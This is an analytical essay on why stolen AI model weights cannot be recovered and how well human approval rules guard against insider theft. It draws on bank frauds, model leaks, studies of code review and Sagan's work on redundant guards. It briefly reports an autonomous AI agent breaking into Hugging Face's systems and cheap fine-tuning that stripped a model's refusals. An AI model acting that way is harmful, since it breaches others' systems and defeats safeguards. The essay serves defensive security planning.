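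The lasting loss was under 7 percent of the $951 million requested, but about 62 percent of the $101 million that left New York. Stopping payments before settlement saved Bangladesh far more than trying to recover the money afterwards. An AI developer could copy a limit on what can leave, but courts and helpful foreign banks are much less use once the weights are out.

### Bybit and approval without the later layers

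Banks can tolerate wrong approvals because limits cap the loss, reconciliation usually finds it, and some of the money comes back. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, had several approvers but very little of this other protection. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 400,000 ether, a digital currency, from one of its wallets, worth roughly $1.5 billion at the time. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

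The wallet released funds only after several authorised people had signed with their own cryptographic keys. These signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The thieves had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the page so that it behaved differently for Bybit.

The signers' screens showed a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but they were signing an instruction to replace the program controlling the sending wallet with one chosen by the thieves. The devices that held their keys didn't show the instruction in a form people could easily check. After the last signature, the thieves needed no more approvals and emptied the wallet.

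Requiring several signatures makes it harder to steal from a wallet by bribing or hacking one person. But here the signers all relied on the same false description, much as the three people at Citibank relied on the same misunderstanding.

The Bybit theft differed from a bank theft in what happened after the approval. No limit applied to the amount, so the signatures could release everything in the wallet. Bybit found out quickly, but the transfers became final within minutes and the thieves controlled the receiving addresses. Bybit therefore had nobody to send a recall to, and no intermediary could become suspicious and return the money, as the Sri Lankan bank had.

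Bybit could only ask other companies to freeze stolen funds that passed through them. In April 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that less than 4 percent of the funds had been frozen, about 69 percent was still traceable, and the remaining 28 percent or so had "gone dark". Tracing the funds doesn't recover them, because investigators can see which address holds the ether but can't move it without the right key.

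Bybit survived the theft because it could replace the stolen ether with any other ether. Within days it had borrowed and bought enough to cover what it owed its customers. An AI developer can't recover from the theft of its weights that way, because the harm comes from somebody else having a copy.

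## Why a copied model cannot be recalled

If an engineer copies a model's weights with a colleague's approval, the developer still has the original weights and the model works for customers as it did the day before, whereas a bank that pays the wrong person is short of money.

### What is missing after a wrong approval

Copying a file only requires reading it, which leaves the original unchanged. A developer can confirm that its weights are intact by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, but copying the file doesn't change the hash. Servers also load all the weights whenever they start running a model, so a busy developer's logs are full of complete reads by authorised accounts, and another large read doesn't stand out.

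The closest equivalent to a stock count would be comparing the log of approvals with the log of reads, much as a bank reconciles two ledgers. This would expose an intruder who read the weights without approval. It would not expose a wrongly approved read, because that read would appear in both logs. The developer would learn of the loss only if somebody noticed where the data went next.

A company that knows about a break-in can still take weeks to find out what the intruders reached. Fireworks AI, which helps more than 10,000 customers train and run models, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company's first notice said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 9 November, Fireworks disclosed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete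 models" in a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Its investigators were looking for damage because they knew there had been an intrusion, but a developer that trusts its engineer has no reason to start looking.

Once a copy of a model's weights has leaked, whoever holds it can make more with only the storage space to keep them. Seizing a stolen drive therefore deprives the thief of the model only if the drive held the sole copy, whereas recovering a stolen warhead leaves the thief without one. Even if a developer somehow deleted 99 copies out of 100, the holder of the last one could replace them all.

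A bank can freeze stolen money in an account because it keeps the ledger that records it, but no intermediary has that control over stolen weights, which need only a machine to run on. A frontier model needs an expensive machine, so a thief without the right processors might have to rent them, and a cloud company could refuse service if it recognised the model. Recognising it would be hard, because a little further training changes the file's fingerprint. A government that stole weights would presumably run them in its own data centre anyway.

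The thief can also change how the copy behaves. In 2023 the researchers Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one processor and less than $200 to train Meta's Llama 2-Chat models to stop refusing harmful requests. The models still did about as well on general tests. Today's largest models would cost more to alter. The developer can't correct a copy it doesn't control, so if it later discovers that the model is dangerously good at something, it can add a safeguard to its own service but not to the stolen copy.

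### What recovery is worth

A simple formula shows how much depends on getting something back. Let L be the loss if the victim recovers nothing, and r the recovered share. Then:

unrecovered loss = L(1 − r)

Suppose a bank wrongly approves a $10 million payment and recovers 90 percent of it, losing $1 million. If a developer wrongly approves the copying of a model worth $1 billion and recovers nothing, it loses the full $1 billion. These numbers are illustrative.

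An approver sees many requests, so the miss rate matters as well. The expected loss is the number of bad requests, multiplied by the miss rate, multiplied by the unrecovered loss from each one that gets through. If the bank and the developer each receive 100 bad requests and can each tolerate an expected loss of $10 million, the results are:

| | Payment | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before recovery (L) | $10 million | $1 billion |
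| Recovered share (r) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Unrecovered loss from one miss | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Highest tolerable miss rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The developer's approvers have to be 1,000 times less likely than the bank's to let a bad request through. A factor of 100 comes from the size of the loss, and only a factor of ten from the bank's ability to recover money.

That factor of ten may overstate how much recovery helps banks when the money is stolen. Bangladesh got back about 38 percent of the money that left its New York account. At that rate, the bank in the example would lose $6.2 million per miss, and the developer's miss rate would have to be about 160 times lower than the bank's. The amount that one approval can release matters more than irreversibility. A bank can cap that amount and still make most of its payments, but an engineer who needs a whole model on a machine can't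 work with one percent of it.

A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would also be very hard to demonstrate. If approvers refused all of 30,000 planted bad requests, the developer could be about 95 percent confident that the approvers' true miss rate was below that level. A single miss would weaken the conclusion. No developer is likely to run a test that large on its own engineers, so a developer that relied on approvers alone couldn't check whether they performed that well.

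The calculation also treats one loss of $1 billion as equal to a thousand losses of $1 million. Most companies would much rather have the thousand smaller losses, which they could plan for. And if L covers only what the developer loses, it leaves out harm to everyone else. Both are reasons for a still lower miss rate.

### Leaks and thefts so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI that more than 100 experts helped to produce, identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but a theft of weights leaves little trace, and a company that noticed one might prefer not to disclose it. The two best-known losses were leaks of copies that developers had deliberately shared.

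In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial use only, approving applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server whose operator Meta could order to delete the weights.

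Meta sent copyright notices about the copies and links it could find. In March the code-sharing site GitHub removed a popular project called llama-dl at Meta's request. The project was a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere, so removing it made LLaMA less convenient to download but did not remove the files. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop.

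Meta's licence had more effect than its notices. Reputable companies had a legal reason not to build products on LLaMA, and several groups trained substitutes that businesses could use. The recovered share was therefore a little above zero if the loss in question was commercial. Someone planning to misuse the model had no reason to care about the licence. (Whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled, since software sets the numbers without a human author choosing them.)

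The second leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for publishing models, and users soon suspected it came from the French developer Mistral. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked version was quantised, meaning it stored each number less precisely to save space.

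Mensch seems to have made no public attempt to have the model taken down. He left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might consider attribution, and other users republished the model in new formats. He also said that the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy's source. A developer might learn from a watermark which customer to stop trusting, and customers who know about it may be more careful, but the developer can't use it to recall a leaked copy.

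Neither leak required a break-in. The leaked copy of Meta's model presumably came from someone Meta had approved, or from someone that person had shared it with. Mistral had approved a company, and one of the company's employees, whom Mistral may never have considered, leaked the model. A second approver at either developer could have prevented the leak only by foreseeing what a stranger would do with a legitimate copy.

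Thieves can also steal models through companies that host them for others. In 2024 researchers at the security firm Wiz tested three such services, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They uploaded malicious models and used them to break out of the software containers that separate customers from one another, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). One of the researchers said they had reached millions of confidential items, including models. Wiz reported the flaws and the services fixed them, but criminals could have used the same flaws to steal models secretly.

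Two breaches in 2026 were real attacks. In July, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

The Fireworks breach came closer to a theft of weights. Accounts differ on which of two intrusions exposed the models. Claims Journal links the exposure to the first, when intruders misused Fireworks' own credentials. 林 describes further damage to customer data from the second, on 24 October, when intruders entered Fireworks' development machines through a cloud company that hosted them.

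It is also unclear what "incomplete" means. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, calls the weights unfinished, which suggests snapshots saved partway through training. A late snapshot may work almost as well as the final model, but a file missing half its numbers is probably useless. Either way, the weights came from Fireworks customers' accounts, and Fireworks did not report that a frontier developer had lost a finished model. The breach weakens the claim that nobody has taken weights, but it isn't the kind of theft the strictest security plans are meant to prevent.

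### Access that a developer can cut off

The group behind the first Fireworks intrusion may not have wanted model weights. Fireworks connected its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to hosted models and resell it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found that this could cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day, and that charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. These losses stopped growing when the access ended.

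Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was reported in April 2026. The users reached the model on machines they didn't control, so closing off their route would end their use of it. They could keep any text it had already produced, some of which might be harmful, but not the model itself. Anthropic could also go on changing the model's safeguards.

A developer that can cancel access to a model still has to do so. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a private key in a public GitHub repository. Anyone who found it could have sent questions to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reported that the key still worked on 30 April, although GitGuardian, a security company, had warned the employee on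 2 March. xAI could have cancelled the key at any point in those two months, but it could not have recalled the weights if the employee had posted them instead.

### When one approval is enough

An approved copy of the weights can lead to irreversible theft only if the requester can read the weights in plaintext and get them out of the developer's systems. Even if the engineer investigating garbled text were a thief with a convincing story, they would need both abilities to steal the weights.

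If the approval only gives the engineer access to a copy-resistant interface, such as a diagnostic tool that reports where numerical errors occur, the engineer never gets a copy of the weights. A badly written tool could still expose them by letting the engineer print any part of the memory.

The engineer might instead get plaintext access on machines with no easy way to move data out. A copy saved there is still under the developer's control, and an administrator can delete it. The recovered share is then close to one, and it falls towards zero as the file leaves. The developer can also limit how fast data leaves, which gives staff time to notice and stop the transfer, but this doesn't stop an engineer who can plug in a drive.

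Some copies have to leave the developer, such as one going to a cloud company that will serve the model to customers. The closest the developer can come to being able to recall such a copy is to encrypt it and keep the key, releasing the key only to particular machines running approved software. If the developer then discovers a mistake, it can refuse to release the key again, and anyone who took the encrypted file can't run it.

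Encrypting the weights offers limited protection. A machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an attacker who can read its memory at that moment gets an unencrypted copy, and withholding the key afterwards doesn't help. If the cloud company can copy the key, the developer no longer controls it. A thief can also keep the encrypted file for years in case the key leaks.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security still needs. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first in importance, which makes sense if nobody expects to recover stolen weights. Using hardware to protect weights and other components while they are in use came fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. Several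 authors disclosed that they work for companies whose services the recommendations could promote, although the services they described were mostly testing, auditing and monitoring AI agents.

LLaMA and Miqu had none of these protections. Recipients held readable files on their own machines, so one careless or dishonest recipient was enough to leak the weights.

### Whether stolen weights lose their value

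A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the loss is as large as $1 billion, because a stolen model, unlike stolen money, loses value as it goes out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. On that estimate, a thief would have the stolen model for about four months before anyone could download a comparable one for free.

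The leaks give this objection some support. In July 2023, less than five months after LLaMA leaked, Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most businesses to use. Mensch called the leaked Mistral model old. Neither company appears to have suffered much from its leak.

Depreciation lowers L but leaves r at zero. Suppose $800 million of the $1 billion loss comes from the developer's lead over its competitors and $200 million from misuse, and the lead's value falls steadily to zero over the four months after release. If the theft happens three months after release, the lead is worth $200 million and the total loss is $400 million. The developer's miss rate then has to be 400 times lower than the bank's in the earlier example. If the theft happens a month later, the miss rate still has to be 200 times lower, because the $200 million loss from misuse remains.

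The usual reply to the sceptic is that a stolen model that can help someone attack a power grid can still do so after it loses its commercial lead, and it still runs without safeguards such as the developer's monitoring. The sceptic can answer that open-weight models run without the developer's monitoring too. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Once an equally capable model is free to download, a criminal gains little from a stolen one, so the marginal risk of the theft also falls.

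That answer is reasonable, but it depends on open models catching up in the abilities that matter. Epoch's figure describes the general frontier, and an open model could match a stolen one on most tests while being much worse at finding flaws in software. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, or decide that a model is too capable to publish. If companies stopped publishing models above some level of danger, the stolen copy would keep its advantage for as long as they held back.

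Four months is also long enough to do irreversible damage. If a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, its developer may give it to defenders first so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. A thief who steals the model at the start removes the defenders' advantage. A thief who steals an unreleased model gets an even longer head start, because the months of testing before release add to the lag.

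The depreciation argument is therefore strongest for old models whose dangerous abilities have all been matched by open models. A developer could reasonably relax its approvals for those, but the argument is weakest for the newest and unreleased models, which engineers are still working on and most often need to access.

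## Approvers who are colleagues of the requester, in work that rewards speed

The person best able to judge a request for access to an unreleased model usually works on that model too. Nuclear two-person teams also need shared expertise, so it doesn't explain why colleagues at an AI company make weaker approvers.

Research requests are new, so their approvers lack the written sequence of steps that a nuclear team can check requests against. If the engineer investigating garbled text asks to save part of the model's memory to disk, that could be a sensible next step or the start of a theft, and the approver can't tell which from any document.

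Approvers and requesters also trade favours. Someone who approves a request on Monday may need the same colleague's approval on Thursday, and an approver who asks awkward questions can expect awkward questions in return. A bank can limit this by keeping the people who initiate transactions in separate jobs from the people who approve them.

The same manager may judge the approver and the engineer requesting access by whether the same model is ready on time, in which case an approver who delays the engineer's work also delays their own. This pressure can lead an honest approver to grant access to an engineer who plans to steal the weights.

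### How much a second colleague adds

Under most two-person rules, the requester is one of the two people. If the requester is a thief, only the approver can stop the request, so the chance that it gets through is the approver's miss rate. A developer might therefore add a second approver.

Let m be the first approver's miss rate, and let c be the chance that the second approver misses a bad request that the first has already missed. A bad request gets through only if both miss it, so:

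joint miss rate = m × c

Suppose each approver alone would miss 30 percent of bad requests, and let c be the chance that the second approver misses a bad request that the first has missed. If their mistakes are independent, c is also 0.3, and both miss 9 percent of bad requests. If they are close colleagues who tend to be fooled by the same things, c might be 0.8, and both would miss 24 percent. The second approver would then stop only 20 percent of the bad requests that the first let through, instead of 70 percent. These values are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on c.

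Adding more colleagues doesn't solve the problem. At these rates, eight independent approvers would bring the joint miss rate below the 1 in 10,000 needed in the earlier example of a $1 billion model. But if each colleague missed 80 percent of what all the previous ones had missed, it would take 37 approvers.

Friendship is only one reason for a high c. Two strangers will probably both approve a request if the only description they see is "debugging inference". Choosing approvers who don't know each other can remove the part of c that comes from loyalty or a shared deadline, but not the part that comes from a useless description.

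The calculation also assumes that the first approver stays as careful as before. If the first approver relaxes because there is a second, so that m rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while c stays at 0.8, the joint miss rate is 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.3 for a single approver who feels responsible.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure. Engineers use redundancy, meaning spare components, to keep a system working when one part fails. Unlike a spare part, an extra guard can change how the others behave.

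Sagan's argument begins with common-mode errors, single faults that bring down everything at once. An extra engine helps an aircraft if another engine stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. An extra guard could be the thieves' accomplice. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, later cited a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

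An extra approver is dangerous in this way when a request needs a signature from only one person on a list. Adding an eleventh person to a list of ten gives a thief another person to bribe, another account to hack and another chance of finding someone who approves requests without reading them. If the extra approver's signature is instead required on top of the others, a corrupt one adds no protection but can't release the weights alone.

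Sagan also described social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspected that this played a part in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and apparently none noticed that its switches were upside down. Norman thought fewer reviewers might have done better. That is a guess, because the reviewers would also have missed the error if they had all trusted the same faulty drawing.

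Bunn and Sagan give a clearer example from the months before Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism group knew about his emails to a suspected terrorist. Each thought the other was monitoring his continuing messages, and neither was. Two approvers who each believe the other has checked the code could make the same mistake.

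The last of Sagan's mechanisms is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because the protection seems stronger. A manager at an AI company might let more people request access to weights because somebody has to approve each request.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but objected that Sagan had assumed the size of the effect. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If guards fail independently, two of them stop 84 percent of attacks, five stop 56 percent and six stop none. When Bunn multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard instead of subtracting 0.15, protection no longer collapsed. When he multiplied by 0.95, protection rose to nearly 100 percent and stayed there beyond 15 guards. No public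 data existed to show which assumption was right.

A larger group can also make better rules practical. Bunn pointed out that a small guard force may not have enough people to put two on every critical task. Similarly, a team of four engineers has little choice but to approve one another's requests, while a large company may be able to find an approver who understands the system and doesn't share the deadline.

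Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. In the simulation, common-mode errors made security fall as the number of guards grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline by itself, but it made the system easier to upset. However, the simulation held the capacity to supervise guards constant as their number grew, and this assumption accounts for much of the result.

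Other critics thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls or used the wrong concept. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary of the debate, the engineer George Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. That objection is weaker for approvers, because one person can refuse a request without help. A second approver is therefore a backup for the first, and Sagan's worry about shirking applies directly.

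At a Stanford panel transcribed in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed. There is even less evidence on approvals of access to model weights, and the nearest comes from ordinary software work.

### What code reviewers catch

In code review, an engineer reads a colleague's change to a program before it joins the shared code. The reviewer sees the code itself and is mostly looking for honest mistakes. An approver who sees only a one-line justification for access to model weights has far less information, and a disguised theft should be harder to catch than an honest mistake.

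Even so, reviewers miss a lot. In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known security flaws. None found every flaw, and more experienced developers weren't reliably better at finding them.

In *Less is More*, an online experiment from 2022, Braz and colleagues asked 150 participants to review code that contained a vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect it. Also giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. An approver who thinks of the task as helping a colleague may therefore miss signs of theft that they would notice if they were looking for them.

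The evidence on reputation is observational. In 2014, Bosu and Carver compared central and occasional contributors to eight open-source projects, assuming that the central ones had better reputations. Central contributors' changes got a first response sooner and were more likely to be accepted, while occasional contributors could wait 2 to 19 times as long for a review to finish. Central contributors may simply write better code, so the difference doesn't prove that reviewers checked their changes less carefully. It does suggest that an insider with a good record would face less delay.

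The best available clue about the effect of time pressure is reviewers' workload. In a 2015 study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Kononenko and colleagues traced bugs back to the code changes that caused them and found that 54 percent of reviewed changes had introduced a bug. Reviewers' workload was among the factors associated with review quality. This doesn't show that hurry caused reviewers to miss bugs, because busy reviewers may also get the hardest changes.

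None of these figures can serve as m for access to weights. A bug may be hard to spot in a thousand lines of code, but the reviewer can read all of them, whereas a thief's request may be technically perfect and wrong only because of the thief's intent.

### Société Générale and the trader's explanations

Banks have the same trouble when the person asking for an explanation can't easily check it. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had secretly bet €49 billion on stock indices. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing the position, or €4.9 billion after deducting the hidden profits he had made the year before.

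*Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's own inspectors, explains how Kerviel hid his bets. He entered fictitious trades that seemed to offset the real ones, then cancelled them before anyone had to confirm or settle them. The inspectors identified 947 of these, as well as 115 pairs of fictitious trades that disguised his profits. When control staff questioned irregularities, he gave false answers and supported some of them with a total of seven forged emails.

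The inspectors found that control staff had mostly carried out the required checks but hadn't looked further when an explanation seemed to resolve the problem. Unless a procedure required it, they also didn't think to report anomalies to their superiors, even when the amounts were high. When they asked Kerviel about a suspicious trade, he often cancelled or changed it, which gave them an immediate solution and a reason to move on.

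He had more trouble hiding the effects of his trading from his managers. The inspectors listed seven kinds of warning that they had failed to act on:

- His declared earnings rose to €43 million in 2007. Of this, he attributed €25 million to trading on the bank's own account, but the strategy he was supposed to be using had earned about €3 million.
- The derivatives exchange Eurex wrote twice in November 2007 with questions about his trading, one of which mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours.
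- Unusually large sums of cash moved through his accounts, including two loans of €500 million in July.
- Staff reported accounting anomalies in April and May for which his explanations didn't make sense.
- His main account paid €6.2 million in brokerage fees.
- His positions pushed the desk €10 million over its risk limit.
- He was reluctant to take holidays, which one manager raised with him four times.

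Any of these might have had an innocent explanation, and they are easier to list after the loss than before it. But Kerviel's manager, who was new to the job and had no trading background, told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions, including those from control staff. Kerviel's declared earnings made up 59 percent of the desk's total, so anyone who investigated them put the desk's best results at risk. During a gap between managers in early 2007, Kerviel validated the March earnings of his own main account.

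A separate reporting line didn't guarantee independence either. The assistant who recorded Kerviel's trades and carried out some of the first checks on them belonged to the operations division, outside the trading hierarchy. When control staff asked about a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged, so it seemed to come from an independent source. The inspectors reported signs of collusion, but the criminal investigation prevented them from questioning the assistant, and they left the matter to the courts. Even an honest assistant would have misled control staff by repeating Kerviel's account.

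The bank was also growing quickly. The number of traders and other front-office staff had risen from 4 to 23 in two years, transactions had doubled in one year, and the department that processed and checked trades was understaffed. According to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, an article on Risk.net, the accountants PwC also found that control functions had too few resources for the amount of trading.

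The French news site Mediapart reported that Kerviel had insisted from the start that his superiors knew about his excesses, which they denied. The bank's inspectors had an obvious interest in concluding that he had deceived his managers. But if Kerviel was right, the managers were worse approvers than the inspectors thought, because they tolerated the risk while it made money.

The fraud came to light through a routine calculation of the capital the bank needed in case its trading partners didn't pay. The staff doing the calculation asked about the supposed partners in the fictitious trades, and Kerviel had no good answer ready.

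The Kerviel case shows how each person in a chain can record a satisfactory explanation when all of them got it from the same person. Most of the checks Kerviel evaded came after he had traded, so the case doesn't measure how often approvers wrongly consent in advance.

### Who pays for a refusal

A colleague who is refused access complains at once, but a wrong approval may never be discovered, so an approver's interests can differ greatly from the developer's. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is bad and that approving it leads to a theft costing the developer $1 billion. Approving a request without checking it then costs the developer $100,000 on average. If a proper check delays the work by a day, at a cost of $5,000, it is worth doing as long as it catches more than one bad request in 20.

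Suppose that one approval in 10,000 made without looking leads to a theft, that investigators would trace only one theft in ten to the person who approved it, and that being blamed would cost that person $1 million in lost earnings. Approving without looking then costs the approver $10 on average, which is less than most people would pay to avoid an argument with a friend.

Bunn and Sagan found that people also bend security rules at places that guard far more dangerous things than a company's software. They do it to meet deadlines, keep up production and stay on good terms with coworkers. Following a procedure exactly takes time away from work that leads to a promotion. Guards at nuclear sites have turned off intrusion detectors because they were tired of investigating false alarms.

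Norman argued that the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat security measures, because following the measures is certain to delay a project, while a theft is only possible. At an AI company, an approver who clicks "yes" at midnight so that a colleague can finish an experiment may think they are being helpful.

Colleagues do have one advantage over remote approvers, because they might know that the requester has just lost a promotion and has been talking angrily about the company. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which 97 percent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand, but the organisations ignored the signs. The study looked only at saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees behaved in the same way.

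Acting on such a suspicion is even harder for the approver than refusing a badly written request. Removing Hasan as a security risk would have been slow and cumbersome, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. His formal evaluations were all positive, despite his poor work and his open defence of suicide bombers. An AI company can't assume that an approver who knows something worrying will act on it, especially if the only way to do so is to refuse a friend and give the reason in writing.

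### Would strong security slow research too much?

Developers could reduce this pressure by accepting slower research, but many people in the industry think they can't. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage sets out the case for this view before arguing against part of it. When he wrote in 2025, no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor in the main race to build language models. He thought it would be untenable for a security measure to slow research by half, or to annoy researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Restricting access to weights means fewer people can contribute, and dividing up information means fewer people look at each problem.

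Security also costs money. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that stopping the most capable states from stealing model weights would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He said that he had no well-calibrated estimate. He wanted governments to get involved because a company that spent that much while others didn't would be at a disadvantage.

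Strict security could also drive staff away. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball predicted that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota for a secret government project. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, answered that even the strictest level wouldn't require a whole organisation to work in sealed rooms, because the harshest rules would apply only to the small groups that have to read a frontier model's full weights.

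Brundage doubts that companies can protect most of their research ideas at a bearable cost, since an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence. Nobody can do that with weights, so strict security is much better suited to them. He also expects costs to fall if companies and governments share the work of developing security tools.

The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, has tried to turn this into a design. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) say they want to preserve the speed of innovation, and the group aims to let companies switch on the full protections within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which probably helped the group stay focused on that aim.

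The draft puts the weights in weight enclaves, isolated network zones that hold only the weights and the systems that must read them directly. Every program there must pass testing and carry an authorised cryptographic signature before it runs, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers can experiment quickly outside the enclaves, on a wider network that is still cut off from the internet. AI systems can run experiments there that no person has fully reviewed, as long as the experiments stay in confined environments.

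This answers much of the objection about speed, but the remaining burden falls on important work. Training, running and fine-tuning a model happen inside the enclaves, as does interpretability research, which studies what a model's internal numbers represent. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that their limits on moving data between sites might make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, which they list as an open question.

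Neither side has measured the slowdown. Ladish's third of a budget is a guess about money, and Brundage's 50 percent is a hypothetical threshold. Ball's prediction concerned a far more drastic arrangement than the one Nevo and the task force have in mind. The objection is convincing if strict rules apply to everyone at a company, but much weaker if they cover only the few systems that read the weights.

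It is strongest for someone like the engineer with the garbled text, who has to see each result before choosing the next step. The draft's rules would require testing and a signature before each new diagnostic program could read the weights. If the engineer needs ten attempts and each takes a day to clear, an afternoon's work will take two weeks. The engineer will want those signatures quickly, and the colleague who approves the requests will understand the urgency.

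## What happens when approvals recur thousands of times

An engineer hunting for a fault may make ten requests in a fortnight, and staff at a large AI company could easily make 10,000 a year. The chance of a breach depends on how many of those requests are malicious, because approving an honest request doesn't let a thief in, however carelessly the approver read it. A small chance of error on each approval therefore doesn't by itself make a breach almost certain, even over 10,000 approvals.

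Let b be the number of bad requests in a year, and let q be the combined miss rate, the chance that a bad request gets past everyone who has to approve it. Approvers stop a single bad request with probability 1 − q. If their mistakes on different requests are independent, they stop all b of them with probability (1 − q)^b, so:

chance of at least one wrong approval = 1 − (1 − q)^b

Suppose two of the 10,000 requests are bad. In the earlier example, the chance that both approvers would miss a bad request was 9 percent if their mistakes were independent and 24 percent if they were close colleagues. The chance of at least one wrong approval is then about 17 percent for the independent pair (1 − 0.91²) and 42 percent for the colleagues (1 − 0.76²). Anyone who set b to 10,000, the total number of requests, instead of the number of bad ones would get practically 100 percent for both pairs and wrongly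 conclude that it makes no difference who approves.

If the number of honest requests doubled and nothing else changed, the chances of a breach would stay at 17 and 42 percent. More requests make a breach more likely only by raising q or b, and they can raise both. Approvers pay less attention, a bad request is harder to notice among thousands of good ones, and a thief who is refused can try again.

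### Rare targets and tired approvers

Psychologists have mostly studied the effect of rarity on attention with pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a rough imitation of an airport baggage scan. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. Wolfe and his colleagues thought that people who keep correctly answering "no tool" stop searching sooner and sooner. Rarity may also make people demand more evidence before reporting a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces false alarms as well as correct detections.

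Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many volunteers had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They ran a similar experiment with 20 people in 2007 and let half of them press another key to reverse their previous answer. Those who couldn't correct themselves missed 10 percent of tools when half the displays contained one and 31 percent when 2 percent did. Those who could missed 4 and 10 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant in so small a group. Nearly all the corrections were of missed tools. A developer could easily copy this by waiting a minute before an approval takes effect, so that an approver who clicked too fast can withdraw it.

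In experiments reported in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looking for a common target and a rare one at the same time missed the rare one more often and took longer to find it. Hasty clicking alone should make them miss both equally often, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

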